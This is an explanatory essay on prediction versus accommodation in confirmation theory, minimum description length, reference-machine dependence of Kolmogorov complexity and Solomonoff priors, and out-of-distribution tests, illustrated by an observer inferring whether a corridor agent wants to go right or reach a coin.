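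Strong predictivism holds that prediction is intrinsically better support than accommodation. This is incompatible with MDL, because neither L(H) nor L(D|H) contains a term for what the observer had in mind. Weak predictivism holds only that successful prediction is a sign of some other virtue in the hypothesis. This could be compatible with MDL, though MDL might not need the sign.

Data can support a hypothesis built to fit them, though an extreme version of predictivism denies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from Colin Howson. Someone draws many tickets from an urn of black and white ones, computes the share that are black, and proposes that the urn contains about the same share. The draws support this hypothesis very well, even though it was derived from them. Similarly, the observer estimates the agent's error rate at 0.05 from the ten slips in 200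 moves, and those same moves are good evidence for the estimate.

John Worrall argues that data used to fix a free parameter support the completed theory only if something else supports its core. The 200 moves favour "go right with an error rate of 0.05" over "go right with an error rate of 0.3", but they don't favour "go right" over "reach the coin". The observer doesn't need the test step to fix any parameter, so Worrall would count it as unconditional support for "reach the coin". His verdicts here match the likelihood ratios, which are 1 for the 200 moves and 19 for the test step.

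### Does a complexity penalty make prediction superfluous?

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that the virtue behind successful prediction is the absence of overfitting, the mistake of building accidental features of the data into a theory. On their view, accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against this mistake.

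They imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor proposes her theory on the basis of the first part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator has all the data before she proposes hers. To compare the theories, Hitchcock and Sober use the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which scores a family of hypotheses by

log P(data | best-fitting member) − k,

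where k is the number of adjustable parameters. If the two theories are the same, or if one can compute and compare their scores, it no longer matters who predicted and who accommodated. But if nobody knows which theories the two proposed, or how they arrived at them, Penny's success is a reason to think that hers has the higher score.

The term L(H) serves the same purpose in MDL. Writing the ten slips into "go right" overfits the record, and it raises the total from 74.3 to 79 bits. An observer who sees these totals doesn't need to ask whether anyone designed the longer hypothesis to fit the slips. To this extent, the penalty makes successful prediction unnecessary as a sign of a hypothesis's quality. But this requires computing the scores, and people who say that an agent "obviously wants the coin" have seldom counted any bits. In such cases, an observer is closer to the one who doesn't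 know how Penny and Annie built their theories, and a successful prediction is again informative about the hypothesis's quality.

Even with perfect scores, Hitchcock and Sober's result supports the redundancy claim less than it seems to. Penny and Annie have the same data, so their case is about whether a theory's history matters once the data have been collected, while the redundancy claim is about whether to collect more. In the corridor, "go right" and "reach the coin" fit the 200 moves equally well and have one adjustable parameter each, the error rate. Their AIC scores are therefore equal, so overfitting isn't the problem there either, and only a situation where the two goals predict different moves can separate them.

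Dowe and colleagues point out that the AIC score estimates how accurate a family of models will be on further data from the same source, which leaves out any test under a changed design. Shiffrin and colleagues list predicting more data under the same conditions and generalising to similar but different situations as separate goals of modelling, and they say that no method can achieve all such goals at once.

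### What predictivists reply

Patrick Maher defends predictivism with a thought experiment about a coin. One person watches 99 tosses, which come out in no apparent order, then recites them and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another person announces all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. According to Maher, this is because the second person probably has a reliable method. Someone guessing at random would get 99 tosses right with probability 2^(−99). Even if the odds against a reliable method had been a trillion to one, 99 correct predictions would make them more than 10¹⁷ to one in its favour.

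Marc Lange responds with a variant of the story, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. The two people then seem about equally trustworthy on the 100th toss. Lange concludes that the contrast in Maher's version comes from the theories, not from prediction as such. In Maher's version, the first person's theory looks like an arbitrary conjunction, a list of claims in which evidence for one doesn't support the others.

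Code lengths explain both versions. The irregular list takes about one bit per toss, so the person who recites it has compressed nothing, and "heads" on the 100th toss is one more arbitrary entry. "Tails and heads alternate" takes a few bits, saves most of the 99 bits needed to list the other tosses, and also predicts the 100th, no matter who proposes it or when. In Maher's version, the person who announces the tosses in advance also makes a short hypothesis available, "the tosses will go as announced". So if the observer knows all the candidate hypotheses and their lengths, the history of the theory adds nothing in either version.

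Roger White, also covered in the encyclopedia, thinks that prediction keeps some advantage even for an observer who has all the evidence. Scientists don't fully know how reliable their principles for weighing evidence are, and a successful prediction suggests that these principles led them towards the truth. Eric Barnes similarly argues that predictive success confirms the background beliefs that led someone to endorse a theory.

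An MDL observer's code contains background beliefs of this kind. By making "go right" shorter than "reach the coin", the observer in effect assumes that agents in corridors tend to have the first goal. Tests on several agents can check this assumption. Suppose a second observer uses a code with the two lengths reversed. For each new agent with the same kind of record, the first observer's mixture gives a step towards the coin on the left a probability of 0.15, and the second observer's gives it 0.85. If five agents all step towards the coin, the odds in favour of the second code grow by a factor of (0.85/0.15)⁵, or nearly 6,000.

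This is the best case for calling such tests a separate criterion, because they test an assumption of the two-part code. Even so, an observer could combine both codes into a larger one, use one bit to specify which applies, and treat the five results as ordinary data. White and Barnes are right that an observer can learn about more than the hypothesis from prediction, but this doesn't require a second rule either.

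Dellsén argues that accommodated data, which were collected before the hypothesis was proposed, have one advantage over predicted data, because nobody could have faked them to support that hypothesis. An observer who has publicly announced that the agent wants the coin has a motive to dismiss an awkward test result as a malfunction, while whoever recorded the original 200 moves before anyone had proposed a goal had no such motive. This is a reason to trust the record of those moves, but it doesn't make the record any better at distinguishing the two goals.

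### Codes chosen after the fact

Everything so far assumes that the observer settled the code before seeing the record. Dowe and colleagues build this condition into strict minimum message length, the exact form of their method. The observer first writes a codebook that assigns an estimate to every possible set of data, using only the prior and the likelihoods. For 100 trials with two outcomes and a uniform prior, the codebook contains just ten estimates of the chance of success. Any result from 94 to 99 successes gets the estimate 0.965. An observer who counted 95 moves to the right in 100 would have to state 0.965, although 0.95 fits better, and would need about 0.4 more bits to encode the moves. The codebook is this coarse because finer estimates would take more bits to state than they save on average.

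Without such a commitment, the penalty for complexity can be avoided. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* (Fatollahi and Alishahi, 2022) discusses a version of this problem, raised by Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober in 1994, in which someone artificially constructs a maximally simple model to fit the data extremely well. In the corridor, such a model could be "go right, except on these ten moves", where the ten moves are the recorded slips. It has no adjustable parameters and gives the record a probability of one, so its AIC score is zero, the highest possible. "Go right" with an adjustable error rate scores about −40.7.

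MDL responds to the problem by counting the list of exceptions toward the description length, and Dowe and colleagues make a similar reply for their method. But the length of the list depends on the code, and an observer who has seen the record can choose a code that names the whole list in one bit, as Grünwald warned. Sterkenburg notes that if one chooses two universal machines after fixing a particular sequence, the difference between its complexities on the two machines can be any size.

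Searching through many hypotheses is a less blatant way of doing the same thing. Deborah Mayo, another contributor to the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites a study that compared a large number of infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. With so many pairs to check, some high correlations were likely to turn up by chance. Mayo says that a hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false, and a correlation picked out of such a search hasn't passed one.

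A code fixed before the observer sees the moves accounts for the number of goals searched. Suppose an observer has 1,000 candidate goals that have nothing to do with the agent, and each makes a definite prediction, no better than a coin toss, about each of ten moves. The chance that at least one goal gets all ten right is about 62%. Picking out that goal from the list takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, which cancels the 10 bits it saves on the moves. If the observer gives the goal a shorter name after seeing the moves, there appears to be a net saving, even though the goal matched the moves by chance.

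*State of the field*, a survey of the debate about novel prediction, describes a scientist who pretends to have predicted results that she had already gathered. It argues that the deception matters because she claims more support than she can get from accommodating results she already had. An observer can deceive readers in the same way by designing a description language to fit the recorded behavior and presenting it as one chosen beforehand. Readers who see only the final code lengths cannot tell when the language was chosen.

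Testing on new moves is a remedy for a rigged code, because the observer can't have fitted the code to moves that haven't happened yet. Suppose someone gives the exact 200-move record a one-bit name but predicts nothing about later moves, so each later move takes one bit to encode. If the code stays fixed, 20 further moves with the coin on the right, including one slip, take 20 bits under this hypothesis and 5.7 under "go right". An observer who suspects the code is rigged can compare the hypotheses on these new moves alone. If the comparison also included the rigged total for the old record, "go right" would need about 103 new moves on average to make up its 73.3-bit deficit.

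These moves don't have to come from an unfamiliar situation. More data of the old kind are enough to expose a code that someone fitted to the record, but not one that someone rigged in favour of one goal, such as a language with 10 bits for "reach the coin" and 20 for "go right". "Reach the coin" would keep its ten-bit lead for as long as the coin stayed on the right. Three steps to the right with the coin on the left would reverse that lead, provided the observer didn't change the code again after seeing them.

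## Does the prediction depend on the language in which length is measured?

"Go right" is three bits shorter than "reach the coin" on one reference machine. An observer who uses another machine may measure different lengths, and perhaps attribute a different goal. Compression theorists usually respond with the invariance theorem, which limits how much the choice of machine can change the measured length.

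### The invariance theorem

Let K_U(x) and K_V(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of its shortest program, on machines U and V. The theorem states that there is a constant c, the same for every x, such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that lets one machine run programs written for another. Putting an interpreter for V's language in front of the shortest program for x on V gives a program that prints x on U, so the shortest such program is no longer than K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. Swapping the machines gives the same kind of bound in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov, Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin reached the theorem independently in the 1960s. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out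 that for programming languages such as LISP and Python, a single constant covers every string.

Not every universal machine qualifies. The same notes describe one that reads a program as a row of 1s, where the number of 1s encodes the program. A 20-bit program could then take about a million symbols, and the gap grows with program length, so no fixed constant can cover it.

The constant holds for all x once the two machines are fixed, but it gives no useful bound if the machines are chosen after x. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string s of a million random bits and an ordinary machine, U_nice, which almost certainly has no short program for s. The probability that random input makes U_nice print s is therefore about 2^(−1,000,000). He then defines a second machine, U_bad, that prints s when its program is the single digit 0. If the program starts with 1, U_bad runs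 the rest of it on U_nice. U_bad is also universal, but random input makes it print s with probability greater than one half.

Kolmogorov expected complexities measured on different "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He concluded that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is unique for practical purposes. A few hundred bits hardly matter for a novel with millions of letters. But the corridor record takes only 74.3 bits in total, and the two goals differ by three bits, so a change of machine could reverse which goal gives the shorter description.

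If changing the machine can lengthen or shorten each hypothesis by up to c bits, it can change the difference in length between two hypotheses by up to 2c bits, and the odds between them by a factor of up to 2^(2c). If c is 100, which is modest by Kolmogorov's standard, that factor can reach about 10^60.

The theorem does guarantee that some choices of goal don't depend on the machine. "Go left" needs 764.6 more bits than "go right" to encode the 200 moves, so no machine that changes each length by less than 382 bits can make "go left" the shorter description. Each further move of the same kind adds about 3.8 bits to the gap on average, so a long enough record rules out a goal that fits it worse, whichever two machines the observers started with. "Go right" and "reach the coin" fit the record equally well, so the theorem gives no such guarantee for the choice between them.

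### A machine with an object detector

Suppose the reference machine used so far, the plain machine, treats a picture of the corridor as a grid of coloured cells. "Right" is one of its basic instructions, while a program for "the coin" has to specify which cells make up a coin. A second machine, the detector machine, has a built-in routine that lists the objects in the picture and their positions. On this machine "the coin" is a short instruction and "right" takes a longer program that compares positions, so the lengths of 17 and 20 bits are swapped. This is one way the reversed code from the test on five agents could arise.

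| | Plain machine | Detector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for "go right" | 17 | 20 |
| Bits for "reach the coin" | 20 | 17 |
| Bits for the 200 moves under either goal | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| Shortest total | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Goal that MDL selects | Go right | Reach the coin |
| Mixture's probability of a step towards a coin on the left | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The 0.85 is 8/9 × 0.95 + 1/9 × 0.05. With the static method, the two probabilities are even further apart, at 0.05 and 0.95.

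The shortest description of the record takes 74.3 bits on both machines. The invariance theorem compares only the lengths of the shortest descriptions, so by that measure the machines agree perfectly about this record. But the prediction about the coin depends on which hypothesis the shortest description uses, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

The commitment claim is true of each observer separately, since each has a shortest goal hypothesis that implies a prediction. But the claim must specify the machine on which the hypothesis is shortest, and the 200 moves give no reason to prefer either machine.

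More moves with the coin on the right wouldn't help, since they leave the odds at 8 to 1 for "go right" on the plain machine and 8 to 1 for "reach the coin" on the detector machine. Two million such moves would take about 573,000 bits to encode. The three-bit difference between the goals is a negligible part of that total, but it still sets the odds, because the 573,000 bits are the same under either goal and cancel out. Theorems about the convergence of predictions don't rule out this disagreement, because the two observers already agree about every move with the coin on the right.

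A single move with the coin on the left is enough to make both observers select the same goal, whichever way the agent steps, because its likelihood ratio of 19 outweighs prior odds of 8 to 1 in either direction. This is a reason to reject the redundancy claim if that claim means that the observer can skip the test.

### Grue emeralds

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem about words and called it the new riddle of induction. He chose a future date and defined a thing as "grue" if someone observes it before that date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. These observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first observed after the date.

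In a language whose basic words are "green" and "blue", "grue" is more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. Goodman added a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before the date and green otherwise. Someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", as "grue if observed before the date, and otherwise bleen".

The corridor example has the same structure, with the coin's position in place of the date. Someone whose only words for directions were "towards the coin" and "away from the coin" would have to define "right" as "towards the coin if it is at the right end, and otherwise away from it". In the lights example, "go right, but turn back if the lights go out" had an extra clause that added bits, so MDL favoured plain "go right". In a language with a single short word for that whole pattern of movement,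 "go right" would need an extra clause instead, and MDL would predict that the agent turns back in the dark.

Goodman proposed relying on "entrenched" words such as "green", which, unlike "grue", people have often used successfully in past predictions. Richard Swinburne proposed a different test, based on the fact that people can tell whether something is green without knowing the date, but not whether it is grue. Both proposals work better for emeralds than for the corridor. People have long predicted behaviour successfully both from directions and from what agents want. An observer can also see that an agent moved right without knowing where the coin is, or that it moved closer to the coin without knowing which end is on the right.

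### Two universal priors

The Solomonoff mixture includes every program, but its weights still depend on the machine. Sterkenburg reports that theorists widely regard this dependence as a main challenge to the approach. As with complexities, the problem arises when two machines are chosen after a sequence is fixed, because their mixtures can then assign the sequence probabilities in any ratio. In Müller's example, the ratio is more than 2^999,999.

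If the two machines are fixed first, their mixtures come to agree in the weak sense that the t-th roots of the probabilities they assign to a sequence of t symbols approach each other as t grows. The t-th root is roughly an average probability per symbol, and an average can hide a disagreement that matters. In the corridor, the odds between the two goals differ by a factor of 64 between the plain machine and the detector machine. The 200th root of 64 is about 1.02, so a difference that reverses the prediction about the coin averages only about 2% per move. Sterkenburg adds that for any two such mixtures there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

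He also questions what the preference for short programs contributes. The mixture learns every computable pattern because it gives each sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any one of its hypotheses gives it. This property, called dominance, holds for any positive weights. In the corridor, a mixture with weights of 8/9 and 1/9 always gives a record at least a ninth of the probability that either goal gives it, and so does a mixture with the weights reversed.

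Sterkenburg relies on a mathematical result that makes the point more general. Feeding a universal machine random digits, which makes short programs more likely, yields the same class of mixtures as choosing computable weights for the hypotheses directly. Only the first method refers to short programs. Similarly, because codes correspond to probabilities, any predictor favours what is short in some code. He concludes that designers of learning methods should examine the particular assumptions their methods make. In the corridor, the relevant assumption is about what agents there tend to want, and each machine's measure of length builds in a different one.

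The weights can still be useful. An observer with good reason to think that most agents in corridors go after coins should give that goal more weight. But that reason would have to come from knowledge of agents, since dominance is equally compatible with the opposite weights.

### Priors that prevent their own correction

The choice of machine can do more damage when an agent acts on the predictions. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses a Solomonoff mixture to predict the results of its actions and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that when predicting computable sequences, changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. No comparable theorem is possible for AIXI.

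The reason is a construction by Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which they call the dogmatic prior. They start with any computable policy and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The new prior is

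ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. It is still a universal prior, because it gives every computable environment some weight.

As long as the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes. The weight of ν, rescaled so that the two weights sum to one, stays at 1/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure that it would lose all future reward by departing from the policy. Its expected future reward from departing is then less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

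Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly. The dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than random guessing. The prior has no such effect on an agent that maximizes only its next reward.

As in the corridor, the weights stay the same because the two hypotheses agree about everything in the record. But AIXI produces its own record, and the dogmatic prior keeps it from taking the one action that could show the prior to be wrong. An observer of the corridor who accepts the redundancy claim, and so never moves the coin, is in a similar position, though without any threat of punishment.

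*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats bad priors as a real problem for AIXI and suggests adding exploration. One method is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acts for a while as if it were true. This is the agent's equivalent of moving the coin. Leike and Hutter warn that exploration thorough enough to overcome any prior can require actions that the agent expects to be very damaging or dangerous. That can be a good reason not to run a test, but it doesn't make the untested prediction any more reliable.

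### Choosing one language

An observer who fixes the machine before seeing any behaviour gets a definite prediction and can't fit the code to the record. But this doesn't settle which machine to fix. One observer could publish the plain machine in advance and another the detector machine, and they would make opposite predictions, both in good faith. The commitment claim would hold for both, relative to the machine each had chosen.

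The observer could also avoid choosing between the machines by adding one bit to each description to say which machine it uses. Each goal then takes 18 bits, one for the machine and 17 for the goal on whichever machine describes it in fewer bits. MDL now has a tie, and the mixture gives a step towards a coin on the left a probability of exactly one half, so neither makes a prediction.

Müller tried to weight machines unequally without relying on anyone's preference. He reasoned that unnatural machines are hard for other machines to imitate. U_bad can imitate U_nice with one extra digit, while U_nice needs the whole million-bit string to imitate U_bad. He therefore considered a random walk in which each machine reads random digits and turns into whichever machine those digits make it imitate. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine could serve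 as that machine's weight.

A random walk over all machines doesn't settle into stable weights. Müller shows this by constructing an endless chain of machines in which the walk moves from the i-th machine to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i). A walk that starts at the beginning of the chain has a probability of at least 0.288 of following it forever. Some smaller sets of machines do have stable weights, but then someone has to choose the set.

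He argues that every similar attempt must fail, because one can always rename the things the strings describe. In the corridor, one observer can write the moves as "right" and "left", and another as "towards" and "away". Given the coin's position, a simple program can translate either record into the other, matching "right" with "towards" when the coin is on the right and with "away" when it is on the left. A rule that treats all such translations alike cannot also rank one of the two goals above the other.

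A less ambitious proposal is to allow only machines that have a short interpreter on some standard machine, and perhaps to require that the standard machine also have a short interpreter on them. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. The limit on interpreter length would also have to be very strict, because with ε at 0.01 the dogmatic machine needs at most seven extra bits to run ordinary programs. In the corridor, the limit would have to be below 1.5 bits to guarantee that "go right" stays shorter than "reach the coin".

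*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) is more hopeful. It argues that choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing how to encode other machines, and that a natural encoding is easier to argue for than a natural machine. This is a good reason to reject U_bad, whose code contains a million arbitrary digits, and perhaps also a language built around "grue". It helps less with the corridor, where a grid of cells and a list of objects are both natural ways to encode a picture. Restricting the observer to natural languages therefore rules out some predictions but can still leave two opposite ones.

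In practice, observers may agree because they share concepts. W. V. Quine suggested that people have an inborn sense of which things are similar, and that natural selection shaped this sense by favouring successful predictions. If so, human observers will rarely disagree about grue emeralds, and their agreement is more than a convention. Their ancestors also had to predict what people and animals would do, so a goal that is short to describe in their language may be one that such agents often have. The prediction then rests on the ancestors' experience, which helped make that description short.

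This support is only as strong as the new agent's resemblance to the agents that shaped the language. If everyone watching the corridor thinks in terms of objects, and so uses the detector machine, they will all expect the agent to follow the coin to the left. If the agent's goal is to go right, its first move has a 95% chance of proving them wrong.

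## Do the guarantees for compression hold outside the training distribution?

An observer who considers only hypotheses defined for every situation and chooses a reference machine has a prediction for a coin on the left. Having a prediction is no reason to trust it, since a table of random numbers could also supply one for every situation. However, compression theorists have proved that predictors based on code lengths do well. If their theorems covered the first move after someone moves the coin, the observer would have good reason to skip the test.

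### Convergence in the long run

Suppose a Bayes mixture contains a list of hypotheses, each with a positive weight w(i), and the weights sum to at most one. The mixture gives a record x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ w(i) Pᵢ(x),

where Pᵢ(x) is the probability of the record under hypothesis i. The consistency theorem, as Sterkenburg states it, says that if one of the hypotheses is the true source of the data, then with probability 1 under that source the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities. The theorem follows from a result that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 and, like dominance, holds for any positive weights.

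In the corridor, however many moves the agent makes with the coin on the right, the mixture assigns a probability of 0.15 to a step towards a coin on the left, even if the agent's goal is to reach the coin. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the mixture's predictions in situations that actually arise. If the coin then moved to the left and stayed there, the theorem would guarantee good predictions eventually, but not for the first move.

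Poland and Hutter point out a related gap in some convergence results, which cover the probability of the symbol that comes next but not those of the alternatives. They prove stronger theorems that also cover the alternatives, but only at each step of the actual history. These theorems therefore don't cover a history that never happened, such as one with the coin on the left at move 50.

More data usually also help the observer find the true hypothesis. According to *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, for many classes of models the probability concentrates on the true one as the data accumulate. One example is the class of biased coins, where any two members assign different probabilities to every toss, whereas the two goals give the same predictions on the corridor record.

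### A limit on the total loss

Sterkenburg also proves a bound that holds after any finite number of outcomes and doesn't assume that any hypothesis is true. It concerns the mixture's regret relative to hypothesis i, which is the number of extra bits the mixture needs to encode the record:

regret = −log₂ ξ(x) + log₂ Pᵢ(x) ≤ −log₂ w(i).

The sum that defines ξ(x) includes w(i)Pᵢ(x) and has no negative terms, so ξ(x) is at least w(i)Pᵢ(x). Taking negative logarithms of both sides and subtracting the code length under hypothesis i gives the bound.

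The proof holds for any situations the agent faces, as long as each hypothesis gives action probabilities in all of them. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* gives a similar result for predictors that receive inputs. On any sequence of inputs, the expected total divergence between the mixture's predictions and the true probabilities is at most ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. This includes sequences in which the coin changes ends after 200 moves. The guarantee therefore extends beyond the training distribution, and the remaining question is how much error it allows there.

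If the agent's goal is to reach the coin, the mixture's total regret relative to that goal is at most log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The table shows when the mixture incurs this regret if the agent moves towards the coin at every step after the change.

| Moves | Mixture's probability of a step towards the coin | Regret in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 recorded moves, coin on the right | 0.95 | 0 |
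| First step towards the coin on the left | 0.15 | 2.66 |
| Second step | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Third step | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| All further steps together | approaching 0.95 | less than 0.01 |

The 200 recorded moves account for none of the 3.17 bits of possible regret, and the first step after the change accounts for 84% of them. By contrast, if an agent goes right, an equal-weight mixture of "go right" and "go left" can never incur more than one bit of regret, and it incurs nearly all of that in the first two moves. Training removes the errors it can reveal, but the rest of the possible regret can still occur in the first situation that distinguishes the remaining hypotheses, however late that situation arrives.

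The regret averages only about 0.013 bits per move over all 201 moves. But on move 201, the agent's actual step is less than a sixth as probable under the mixture as under the agent's goal.

The bound grows with the length of the true hypothesis. If the true hypothesis were "reach the coin" and it took 40 bits more to state than "go right", the bound would be about 40 bits.

The bound also limits the mixture's regret only relative to the hypotheses on the list. Suppose the agent wanders at random when the coin is on the left, and makes 50 moves in each of two directions. Encoding these 100 moves takes about 220 bits under either goal, and therefore also under the mixture, though recording them directly at one bit per move takes only 100. The mixture's regret is still zero, because neither goal on the list gives a shorter encoding.

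Sterkenburg compares this kind of guarantee with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed, and tried to show instead that it succeeds if any method does. Similarly, a mixture stays within a fixed number of bits of whichever listed hypothesis turns out best. That is a good reason to use a mixture over a long series of predictions, but it doesn't make the next prediction reliable.

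### Predicting with the shortest hypothesis alone

The commitment claim assumes the static method, whose guarantees are much weaker. Poland and Hutter measure error by the squared difference between the predicted and true probability of each possible outcome, and bound the expected total error over an infinite sequence. They assume that the true hypothesis is on the list, with weight w.

| Method | Bound on the total error | Bound if w = 1/9 |
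|---|---|---|
| Bayes mixture | ln(1/w) | 2.2 |
| Dynamic MDL, rescaled | 1/w + ln(1/w) | 11.2 |
| Static MDL | 21/w | 189 |

A hypothesis of L bits has a weight of about 2^(−L), so the mixture's bound grows in proportion to L, while the other two bounds grow roughly as 2^L. For a true hypothesis of 20 bits, the mixture's bound is about 14 and the static method's is about 22 million. Bounds of the same order hold for MDL when the predictor receives inputs, whatever the sequence of inputs.

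These figures are worst cases. In the corridor, one wrong prediction by the static method adds 1.62 to the total, and the observer switches goals after one step towards the coin. The worst case is worse when there are many rival hypotheses. One of Poland and Hutter's examples also applies to an agent that always goes right and never slips. Suppose the observer considers 1,000 hypotheses of equal length. One is "always go right", and the others are "go right until move n, then go left for good", for each n from 1 to 999.

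Each move to the right eliminates one hypothesis. The dynamic method still gives a left turn a probability of one half on every move up to the 999th, because one remaining hypothesis predicts the turn and is as long as those that don't. Its total error is 499.5. The mixture takes into account how many hypotheses remain, so it initially gives a left turn a probability of 1/1,000, and its total error is about 1.3. The static method must use a single remaining hypothesis. If the observer breaks ties in favour of the one that turns soonest, the method wrongly predicts a left turn 999 times.

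Like "reach the coin," the rivals in this example match the true hypothesis throughout the record and differ from it later. An observer who finds out that one rival is wrong learns nothing about the rivals that differ even later.

Poland and Hutter also describe a milder case, in which the agent tosses a fair coin and the rival hypotheses say the coin is slightly biased. The total error again grows in proportion to 1/w, but it is made up of small errors that shrink over a very long time, and they consider this tolerable in practice. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* confirms that MDL's predictions converge with probability 1, but exponentially more slowly than the mixture's. An observer who relies on the shortest hypothesis alone can therefore expect to recover from a change in the situation, but possibly after many more mistakes than one who uses the mixture.

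### Sampling error and extrapolation

Another reason for caution is that the usual statistical methods for choosing between models balance fit against simplicity mainly to allow for sampling error, which comes from having only a finite sample. The notes for *lecture 21* of a statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University define a model's generalisation error as its expected loss on new data from the same distribution. A model's loss on the old data equals this error plus a random term with an average of zero. A penalty for complexity guards against choosing models whose loss on the old data is low only because of the random term.

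Moving the coin causes a different kind of error, which a larger sample of the old moves would not reduce. Simple models may also tend to extrapolate well, but a method that sets its penalty by the size of the sampling error does not account for extrapolation, so it would capture only part of what makes simplicity useful.

Cross-validation, a common check on a model's predictions, doesn't solve this problem. The researcher divides the data at random, fits each model to one part and scores its predictions on the other. Busemeyer and Wang (2000) point out in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology* that the two parts come from the same experimental design, so they become practically identical as the sample grows. The model that fits a large first part best will almost certainly predict the second part best too. In the corridor, every random division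 of the 200 moves has the coin on the right in both parts, so the two goals tie.

### Testing on a new design

Busemeyer and Wang recommend a different check, the generalisation criterion. They divide the experimental conditions, rather than the observations, into a calibration design and a generalisation design. The researcher estimates each model's parameters precisely on the calibration design, then keeps them fixed to predict the results in the new conditions. If the models' predictions don't differ enough, the researcher has to choose other conditions. Otherwise, the researcher selects the model with the smallest prediction error. In the corridor, the 200 moves would be the calibration design and fix the error rate at 0.05, and the coin on the left would provide the generalisation design.

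Busemeyer and Wang's first example concerns how often consumers buy a product, depending on its usefulness to them. The true curve is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1. They fit a straight line, a cubic polynomial and a logistic curve, which is also S-shaped but differs slightly from the true curve, to the lowest 350 of 500 levels of usefulness. They use the exact purchase rates, so there is no sampling error. The cubic fits the 350 levels best, with an excess loss of 0.21 over the true curve, compared with 1.61 for the logistic curve and 15.85 for the line. On the remaining 150 levels, the logistic curve predicts best. The cubic bends the wrong way there, and the line predicts probabilities above 1.

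The second example uses 29 choices between risky payoffs. The calibration design contains 17 choices with small to medium payoffs, and the generalisation design contains 12 with large ones. Busemeyer and Wang simulated 2,000 answers per choice from a psychological model that they had fitted to real data from students, and repeated the simulation 55 times. In that model, people find it harder to tell two options apart when the payoffs vary more. Only one of the three models compared includes this principle, but it wrongly treats the value of money as proportional to the amount. Lower scores are better in both columns.

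| Model | Adjustable parameters | AIC on the calibration design | Misfit on the generalisation design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversimplified | 1 | 840.8 | 6,420 |
| Overly complex | 6 | 44.8 | 74,216 |
| With the right principle | 2 | 176.8 | 272 |

AIC penalises the complex model for its six parameters but still ranks it first. The complex model's lead over the model with the right principle converts to about 95 bits. On the large payoffs, it trails that model by about 53,000 bits and does worse than even the one-parameter model. Busemeyer and Wang designed both examples, so the results show that a penalised fit can mislead about new conditions, but not how often it does.

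By the chain rule, MDL adds up the losses on the old and new conditions, while Busemeyer and Wang's generalisation criterion counts only the losses on the new ones. This makes little difference in the corridor, because both goals predict the old moves equally well. The criterion would ignore the three-bit advantage that "go right" has under MDL, but one step towards the coin on the left would lead either rule to select "reach the coin".

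MDL and the generalisation criterion can disagree in other cases. In a variant of the first example, Busemeyer and Wang fitted a fifth-degree polynomial to the middle 100 levels, and it again extrapolated worse than the logistic curve. When they refitted both to all 500 levels, the polynomial did far better, with an excess loss of 0.006 against 1.75 for the logistic curve. With enough data from all the levels, MDL would choose the polynomial too, since the better fit would eventually shorten the description by more than the extra coefficients lengthen it. The polynomial would still do worse on the generalisation criterion because of its failed extrapolation. The redundancy claim is therefore false for someone who adopts this criterion. It can hold only for an observer who wants a description of all the data, old and new, rather than a model chosen for how well it has extrapolated.

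The criterion assumes that the parameters stay the same in the new conditions, but an agent might make mistakes more often in an unfamiliar-looking corridor. This matters little here, because "reach the coin" will still tend to beat "go right" as long as the agent heads for the coin more than half the time. Busemeyer and Wang add that a skilled researcher will usually find more revealing conditions than a random division would. Finding them requires knowing where the rival models disagree, which the observer can work out from the hypotheses before running any test.

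In *Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method*, Ahn, Busemeyer and colleagues (2008) applied the criterion to people performing two gambling tasks, the Iowa and the Soochow. In both tasks, participants learn from wins and losses which choices pay off. The researchers estimated the parameters of eight learning models for each participant on one task, then used those estimates to predict the same participant's choices on the other. They also scored how well each model fitted the choices used to estimate its parameters.

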